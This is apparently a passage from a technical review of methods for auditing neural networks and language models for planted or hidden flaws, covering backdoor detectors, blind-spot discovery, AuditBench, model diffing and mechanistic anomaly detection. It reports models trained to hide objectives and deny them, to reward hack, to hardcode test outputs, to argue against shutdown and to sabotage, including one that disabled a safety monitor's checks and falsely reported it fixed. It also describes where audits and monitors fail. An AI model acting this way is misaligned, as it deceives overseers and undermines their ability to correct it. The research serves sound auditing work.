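The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean models the experimenters include. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models in a test that included a different learning rate, which sets how large each training adjustment is. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a detector with a true rate of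 39 per cent would flag none of six clean models about one time in twenty.

Other tools check each prompt or reply while the model runs, so their rates are per input rather than per model. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) wrongly flagged 5.2 to 7.6 per cent of ordinary prompts on clean models. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 2.2 per cent for updates, since a model may receive millions of prompts.

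### Discovering error groups

An error group has no trigger to reconstruct. The tester starts with labelled images and looks for a common feature among those the network gets wrong. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, call these groups blind spots and propose a method named PlaneSpot:

1. Run the images of one class through the network and record the activations just before its final layer.
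2. Compress each list of activations to two numbers, so that similar images lie close together on a plane.
3. Add the network's confidence in the correct class as a third number, and group the images into clusters.
4. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while one of 200 images with 60 errors scores 0.3 × 60 = 18. The first ranks higher although it contains fewer errors. A person then looks at the top clusters and tries to describe what the images in each one share.

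To measure recall, Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to say whether a square was present. They planted one to three blind spots in each network, each by mislabelling all training images with a chosen combination of features. They counted a blind spot as found if at least 80 per cent of its images fell into clusters where at least 80 per cent of the images came from that blind spot. They repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50 per cent.

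| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the easier thresholds. Recall also fell when a network had more blind spots, partly because the methods merged several into one cluster. Most methods were worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots. Plumb and colleagues could not count false discoveries for the photographs, because a cluster that matched no planted blind spot might be a natural blind spot.

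In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used natural errors to test the last step, in which a person describes the group. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs, chosen by Domino, by PlaneSpot or at random from the network's mistakes. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the network might do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers found enough new matching photographs to check 136 of the descriptions, and counted one as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

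By this measure, 73 per cent of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, against 49 per cent for PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct. The tools select mistakes, so they can show ten misclassified photographs of zebras with people even if the network correctly classifies ninety others like them. The three students who saw each set all agreed on a description for only a quarter of the sets chosen by the two tools.

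These percentages measure how often a reported error group was real. They don't measure recall, because nobody knew how many natural error groups the students and tools had missed.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues raise this objection, noting that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. Their patch and style triggers worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time, while the triggers based on ordinary objects, which they consider the most realistic, worked only 31 to 43 per cent.

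Planting can also leave traces that a natural flaw would not. The best detectors in the Trojan Detection Challenge learned to recognise the effects of a particular way of inserting backdoors. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may also be present in every "clean" reference network, so comparing a suspect network with them would not reveal it.

Experimenters may also discard the harder cases. In Plumb and colleagues' main experiment with photographs, 65 of 90 networks learned all the blind spots intended for them, and the researchers left the other 25 out of the recall figures. This is reasonable, since a method can't find a flaw that isn't there, but it favours flaws strong enough for the experimenters to confirm.

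The ranking of methods may also differ between planted and natural flaws. PlaneSpot found more planted blind spots than Domino in photographs, while Domino led to more correct descriptions of natural errors. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies measured different things and the study of natural errors had few participants.

Some evidence points the other way. Reese and colleagues report that networks often develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that some of TrojAI's methods can help find them. One of Casper and colleagues' new tools was among the best at revealing planted triggers, and it also automatically reproduced natural weaknesses that earlier researchers had found by hand. The effects of the number and narrowness of blind spots appeared in both shapes and photographs, although the recall figures did not carry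 over.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because an attacker can design a backdoor to evade detection, as teams did in the challenge. Recall on planted flaws is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on recall for natural ones. If a method misses obvious planted flaws, there is little reason to trust it when it reports no similar natural flaws. Even a method that finds all the planted flaws may miss flaws of another kind.

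## Experiments with language models trained to hide a behaviour

Many unwanted behaviours in language models have no fixed trigger. A model may flatter every user, or favour one country's interests in conversations about foreign policy, and an auditor has to describe that behaviour in words. The auditor can ask the model about it, but the answer may be false. Researchers recreate this problem by training a model to behave in a certain way, then training it not to admit this, and asking someone who hasn't been told about the behaviour to identify it.

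### The 2025 auditing game

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a chat assistant's replies during training, so that the developer can adjust the assistant towards high-scoring replies.

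The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way. The model exploited the other five errors too, although they had appeared only in the documents. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models give them high scores. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of earning high scores.

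Three of the four teams could study the model and a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth had no training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours as a clue. They then had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. Once the successful teams found the few documents about reward-model errors, they could read the full list or prompt the model for everything it had learned on the subject. In the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into "features", many of which match recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until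 one led to the documents.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence found the documents just as well, so the features had not necessarily revealed a secret in the model's activations. The features were more useful when the search started from a strange reply. A search based on a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features helped cause the model to include chocolate.

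Three successes out of four is weak evidence about auditing in general. The teams knew something was wrong with the model and received a clue. Anthropic also warns that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it appears to be generating training data.

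All the models in the main experiment started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and played a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways:

- *Transcripts.* The model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Documents.* The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

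At this stage, Sheshadri and colleagues found confessions, meaning replies that stated the hidden behaviour, on about 9 per cent of test prompts for the transcript-trained models and 51 per cent for the document-trained ones. To suppress confessions, they used automated red teaming to extract them and had a language model rewrite the replies without the revealing parts. In the milder form of training, the models learned from the rewritten replies. The stronger form, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions, and it cut the confession rates to about 1 and 2 per cent respectively.

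The experiments used 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession. An investigator agent, which was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 with auditing tools, examined each one. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing and change that model's instructions, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judging model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

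Three of the tools change how the agent draws text from the model:

- *Text completion* removes the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of plain text.
- *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply.
- *Prefilling* fixes the first words of the reply and lets the model carry on from there.

Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which another language model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results.

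| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In honesty steering, researchers derive a pattern by comparing honest replies with dishonest ones, then add it to the model's activations. This should make the model more truthful, but it made the agent's results worse.

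These averages combine very different results for the training methods. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, so its average on transcript-trained models must have been about 31 per cent. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well repeat them when given plain text to continue. Transcript-trained models saw only examples of the behaviour, so they have no such description to repeat.

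Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models with the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with the stronger training. There, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training.

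Sheshadri and colleagues also used 12 of the models to develop the tools. The published rates include results on those models, so the tools may do slightly worse on models that weren't used to develop them.

### When an agent has the evidence and misses the answer

A tool can reveal a behaviour without helping the agent to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without an agent and asked a judging model whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but brought little or no improvement when the agent used them.

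One reason is that agents don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed some behaviours in document-trained models that agents with the plain version found in only about 15 per cent of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

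Misleading evidence can also distract the agent from a better approach. Models under honesty steering often claimed to have faults they didn't have, which agents spent their time investigating. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly one-third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries identified a model's deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

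Agents can have relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the listed test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed active features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and never tested for the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

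When the agent did follow up a clue, its success rate sometimes rose sharply. Using chat alone, it identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, and in 15 with scaffolded text completion. A negative audit result therefore depends on the investigator's judgement as well as the quality of its tools.

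### What ten guesses count as finding

AuditBench's success rate is a lenient form of recall, because a run succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right. An auditor of a real model would have to check all ten to find out which were right. The judge accepts only the planted behaviour, so an agent gets no credit for finding a bad behaviour that Llama already had.

The average of 35.5 per cent could mean either that the agent always finds about a third of the behaviours and never finds the rest, or that it finds each behaviour about a third of the time. Repeating the audit helps only in the second case. AuditBench's results contain some of each. Using chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but rarely detected the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. If a behaviour turns up in 1 run out of 16, sixteen audits would give an auditor 160 guesses to check,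 of which perhaps only one would be correct.

Suppose somebody could check every guess perfectly, and thought beforehand that a model had a 10 per cent chance of hiding a behaviour. If the audit has recall *r* and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.1(1 − r) / (0.1(1 − r) + 0.9)

If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10 to about 1.5 per cent at the 86.6 per cent recall that scaffolded text completion achieved on the easiest models. At the 22.2 per cent average recall on the hardest models, it falls only to about 8 per cent, so the audit provides very little reassurance.

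AuditBench can't measure how often an agent would accuse a clean model, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent must always give ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that included clean models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without this training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported the problem fixed.

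An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. The auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this information disappeared when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report.

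These models were not trained to hide their sabotage from an audit, and one of them wrote about its secret goal in its reasoning. The result is good evidence that this procedure can catch a model that sabotages openly, but it is little evidence of whether the procedure can catch one that conceals its behaviour.

### Comparing a model with a reference version

An auditor who has the model from before its final training can compare the two versions to find what changed. This excludes many distracting behaviours that both versions share. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces two ways to make this comparison.

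The first works on the weights. It subtracts the original weights from the new ones and splits the difference into simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W(new) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of one pattern, and *u* and *v* are lists of numbers that define it. This breakdown into patterns is called a singular value decomposition, or SVD. The auditor adds only the strongest pattern back to the original weights and questions the resulting model. The auditor hopes that this pattern carries the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones carry the training against confession. If so, the model has the behaviour but no longer hides it.

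*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports results for AuditBench's models. The researchers asked each altered model 15 general questions about unusual traits and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. GPT-5 succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of the models trained on documents but only 18 to 38 per cent of those trained on transcripts. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the investigator was a different, probably stronger model and worked from a fixed set of answers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proven their explanation of why the method works.

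AuditBench suits this method unusually well because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour and the training changed the weights mostly along one or two patterns. The model from the 2025 auditing game has 52 behaviours, and its strongest pattern alone revealed nothing. With the three strongest patterns, the investigator named 3 of the 52 and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

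The second method in the ICML work, adversarial decoding, doesn't need the models' weights. It compares the scores the two models give each possible next token and exaggerates the differences, which can bring out words the new model would rarely write otherwise. It performed as well as the SVD method. When the original model is unavailable, the auditor can use a copy of the new model with safety instructions as the reference.

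Auditors can also compare two models by their whole replies. According to *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that reads both models' outputs does about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually describes the differences more abstractly. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents with access to two versions of a model outperformed auditors with access to only one when a change in behaviour was subtle. But on one model with a secret behaviour, the agents found real differences without finding the intended one, which the researchers attribute to how that model was built.

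As with clean reference networks, comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a flaw they share. A developer's final training also makes many wanted changes, so a harmful change would be one difference among many, unlike in AuditBench.

### Turning activations into words

The team without training data failed in the 2025 game. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried the same problem with a tool that describes a model's activations in English. It uses two further copies of the model. One reads a list of activations *h* and writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the average of

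|h − rebuilt h|²

as small as possible. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild the activations accurately. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which kept the descriptions in normal English. The descriptions still contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific source that the text never mentioned. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more often true if they recurred at several points in a text. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what a model was computing.

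For the audit, the researchers gave the tool to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the 2025 game. The agent won if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited known errors in reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that labelled this behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

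That is a large improvement, but the agent still missed the objective at least 85 per cent of the time. Success also depended on which layer's activations the tool was trained on. Its output mentioned reward models when the layer was about halfway through the model, but not when it was two thirds of the way through. The researchers knew which layer to try from earlier work, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

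Agents also did better when they could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, than when they could search all the training data. They tended to assume that a fault came from the later stages of training, so they searched that data first when they had it.

The auditor doesn't have to ask about a particular behaviour, so the descriptions can reveal a kind of failure that the auditor has not thought of, provided somebody recognises it as a failure. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness (awareness of being tested) in 16 per cent of cases, although Claude's output never mentioned it. They showed such signs in under 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers flagged a transcript if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned evaluation awareness, so these percentages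 are useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strong the awareness was.

Other researchers try to make the model report on itself. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an earlier method called Introspection Adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, in this case trained on many models with known behaviours and then attached to a new one. Across seven models with hidden behaviours, the rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100 per cent. Where the method failed, more than 95 per cent of its reports described behaviours the model didn't have.

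Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each suspect model. They measure how the model's activations on its own training data differ from those on neutral text, then train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. But it requires the data that implanted the behaviour. Access to such data also distinguished the successful teams from the unsuccessful one in 2025.

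### Limited-parameter finetuning

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) looks at how easily a model learns a behaviour through finetuning (further training of a finished model), instead of asking the model about it. If a model already behaves badly in rare situations, a small adjustment may be enough to make it behave that way everywhere. A model without the behaviour has to learn it from scratch, which should take larger changes.

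The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour.
2. The auditor finetunes the model on them, usually for 100 steps, but lets only a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the trainable weights change.
3. A judging model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in replies to new prompts.
4. The auditor repeats this with other values of *p*, and with control models or control behaviours.

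To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn in any case, the researchers divide by the score from finetuning all the trainable weights:

R = score with fraction p / score with all weights

An *R* near 1 means that changing a few weights was almost as effective as changing all of them. If *p* is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

The first experiment used five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model had a hidden behaviour that appeared only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies, and the other behaved well regardless. The five behaviours were accepting flawed reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, stopping partway through a task, arguing against being shut down, and recommending short-term pleasures over better long-term choices. Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of tricking the models into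 revealing these behaviours, with 100 replies for each, and could not tell the two models in each pair apart. After they finetuned 5 per cent of the weights on 450 examples, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs.

They also tried the method without control models, by finetuning each of the five flawed models on all five behaviours. With 5 per cent of the weights, four of the models learned their own behaviour almost fully, but none of the other behaviours that well. The exception was the model that stopped partway through tasks, a behaviour that all five models struggled to learn.

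For a harder test, Kane and colleagues used smaller versions of AuditBench's transcript-trained models, with the stronger training against confession. They screened thirteen and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original model did. The finetuning examples were related to each hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. For the model biased against AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. The method distinguished all seven models from the original, most clearly when 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter's weights could change.

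Finding seven out of seven does not amount to 100 per cent recall on AuditBench, because it leaves out the six rejected models. These included the models with flattery, self-promotion and a subtle preference for Russian interests, and subtle behaviours like these may be the ones that most need a sensitive method. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

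They also tried it on flaws that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it learned to do so openly from a smaller share of its weights than two other models did. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they used WeirdChat, a catalogue of odd behaviours found by a large search over prompts, as evidence of which behaviours the model already had. The search had found prompts that made Qwen falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the adapter's weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

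The Qwen result is encouraging because it concerns a natural flaw and agrees with the result of an entirely different method. But it covers only three behaviours in one model, and the search may have missed prompts that elicit the other two.

The auditor must also name the behaviour in advance to write the examples. Limited-parameter finetuning is therefore suited to cases where the auditor knows what kind of failure to look for but not which input triggers it. It can indicate that Qwen is inclined to make false claims about running code even if the auditor can't find a prompt that triggers them, but it doesn't reveal the prompt. It can't uncover a behaviour that nobody thought to test, and each new suspicion requires new examples and another round of finetuning.

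### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Planting a behaviour by finetuning can make it easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text, unrelated to the planted subject, before and after finetuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled the finetuning data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may share this weakness, and that harmful behaviour emerging more diffusely during training may be harder to audit. The difference between planted and emergent behaviour would matter most for methods that compare weights or activations.

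*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a case closer to natural misbehaviour. Researchers trained a model to reward hack, which means earning high scores by exploiting weaknesses in how its tasks were graded. In simulated versions of recent cybersecurity incidents, the model carried out unauthorised attacks every time, while the version from before this training never did. Yet the researchers found it very hard to detect this misalignment with normal behavioural evaluations. This is only one model, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on the higher AuditBench rates.

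In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural flaws. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, while many natural flaws involve no concealment. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, which anyone could see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation descriptions to trace the cause to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. This is good evidence that the descriptions can help explain a natural flaw, but the researchers had noticed the failure before they used them.

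AuditBench's results show how uncertain any estimate for natural flaws must be. Average success rates on the same 14 behaviours were 51.3 or 22.2 per cent, depending only on how the researchers had implanted and concealed them. Nobody knows which training method, if either, produces models that resemble a real model with a hidden fault. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing every auditing tool on models trained in many ways. If a tool works on only one kind, an auditor has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a model whose faults have an unknown origin.

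## Detectors that flag unusual inputs or unusual internal activity

Anomaly detection, unlike limited-parameter finetuning, doesn't require the auditor to have thought of a failure before testing for it. The auditor collects inputs that they trust the network to handle well, builds a statistical model of what is normal for those inputs, and flags anything that differs too much from it. In principle, this could catch an unknown kind of failure the first time it occurs.

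The approach assumes that failures look unusual, but a network can handle an unusual input correctly, and a failure can look normal. A photograph of a rare breed of dog may be unlike anything in the reference set, yet the network may label it correctly. And if a chat model flatters every user, the reference set will contain flattery too, so the detector won't flag it. If a detector doesn't flag an input, that shows only that the input resembles the reference set in whatever the detector measures, which may be the network's confidence, the position of its activations, or the way it reached its answer.

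### Confidence in the answer

A classifier normally ends by turning its scores z₁, z₂, …, zₙ for the *n* classes into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The simplest detector flags an input if the network's largest class probability is low. If the network gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax function converts these to a top probability of 67 per cent, which might be low enough for the detector to flag the input.

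But the probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes the network knows, so it has no output for "none of these". If a picture of random noise produces scores of 8, 1 and 0, the network gives the first class a probability of 99.9 per cent. This detector also misses confident errors on ordinary inputs, such as the white dog labelled as a cat. A refinement called ODIN rescales the scores and alters the image slightly before taking the top probability. This tends to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones more clearly.

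### Distance between activations

Another approach is to compare an input's activations with those of the reference set. Let a(x) be the list of activations that input *x* produces in one layer, μ the average of these lists over the reference set, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how neurons vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

d(x) = √[(a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)]

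Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, that usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Activations of (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the average. But their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the neurons rarely move in opposite directions. The detector can therefore flag an unusual combination even when each neuron's value is unremarkable. The surprise scores that testers use to choose test inputs work in a similar way.

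### Critical paths

Methods like this often treat each layer separately. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, instead follow a path through the whole network, with one neuron from each layer. They choose the paths for each class as follows:

1. Pick a neuron at random from every layer.
2. Record the activations of these neurons on training images of the class, and fit a tight boundary around them.
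3. Set a threshold that 95 per cent of normal images pass, and count how many images from a set of known anomalies fail it.
4. Replace one neuron with another from the same layer, and keep the change if the path now catches more anomalies. Repeat this 5,000 times.

The finished detector uses a voting rule to combine 21 paths for each class. The table compares four detectors on a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs. It shows the share of unusual images each detector caught when it also flagged 5 per cent of normal images.

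| Unusual images | Top probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance | Critical paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from TinyImageNet | 36.1% | 55.8% | 46.6% | 98.2% |
| Photographs from LSUN | 38.8% | 63.4% | 56.9% | 99.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 27.9% | 43.6% | 23.3% | 90.7% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 7.8% | 58.4% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Fooling images | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Fooling images are meaningless patterns evolved until the network assigns them to a class with high confidence, so detectors based on confidence miss them.

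Critical paths did best in every row, but step 3 requires known anomalies. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from TinyImageNet, so the first row is weak evidence of how well the method detects anomalies that its designers had not foreseen. The house numbers are a fairer test, and the detector still caught 90.7 per cent of them. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

### Familiar outputs produced for unfamiliar reasons

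An output can look normal even though the network produced it in an abnormal way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) proposed looking for such cases. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has learned but its outputs don't reveal.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. It usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. Somebody who sees only the predicted pictures can't tell these cases apart. His plan is to collect cases in which the diamond really stays in place, explain in terms of the network's weights why it predicts a diamond in those cases, and then check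 whether the same explanation covers each new case.

More generally, let f(x) be a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the detector asks how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that normally make *f* vary. Any large remainder is a mechanistic anomaly. The input itself need not be strange. A network may process an ordinary input in an abnormal way, or a very strange input in the normal way.

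Christiano hopes this could expose deceptive alignment. The same parts of a network could produce accurate answers during training and false ones after release, but for different reasons. If a detector flagged the first false answer, the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano concedes that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, where even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

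The plan depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have in 2022. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the behaviour of real models would be impossible. Another problem is that an unusual reason is not necessarily a bad one. Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, discussed how mechanistic anomalies relate to bad behaviour in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). Other researchers have tried practical approximations without waiting for the theory. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that a detector of this kind only has to detect that the network's reasons have changed, so nobody needs to understand them.

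### Tests on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such approximations on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They finetuned the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, which included "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, the populations and locations of cities, science, and the sentiment and logic of sentences.

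The detector learned what was normal from a reference set of easy questions with Alice-like names. It then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names not in that set. This test is demanding because hard questions are themselves unusual compared with easy ones.

An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could score well by detecting that "Alice" was missing from the prompt. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became easier on only one task and much harder on many. Some of the earlier success had probably come from detecting which name was in the prompt.

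The researchers again used AUROC to score how well the detectors separated Bob-like from Alice-like cases, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The Mahalanobis distance between activations averaged 82 per cent on Mistral and 74 per cent on Llama, but scores varied widely between tasks. The next table gives the average and best results across detectors for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
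|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 96% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 89% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Sentiment | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

On Llama, the average was close to or below chance for all five non-arithmetic tasks. In three of them, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so in the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did badly. The population task was also harder because the correct answer was "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, a shift that detectors handled on Mistral but not on Llama.

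Johnston and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, but most of them succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, scores for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours, and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts sparse-autoencoder features never seen in the reference set. Methods that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining them with the activations did not improve the results. Running several detectors may therefore add much less assurance than one would expect from their number.

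Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 83 per cent in these cases and 79 per cent when the rule gave a wrong answer. It was detecting a different way of answering rather than errors, as Christiano's proposal requires. But many of its alarms would be about correct answers, and someone would still have to decide which alarms mattered.

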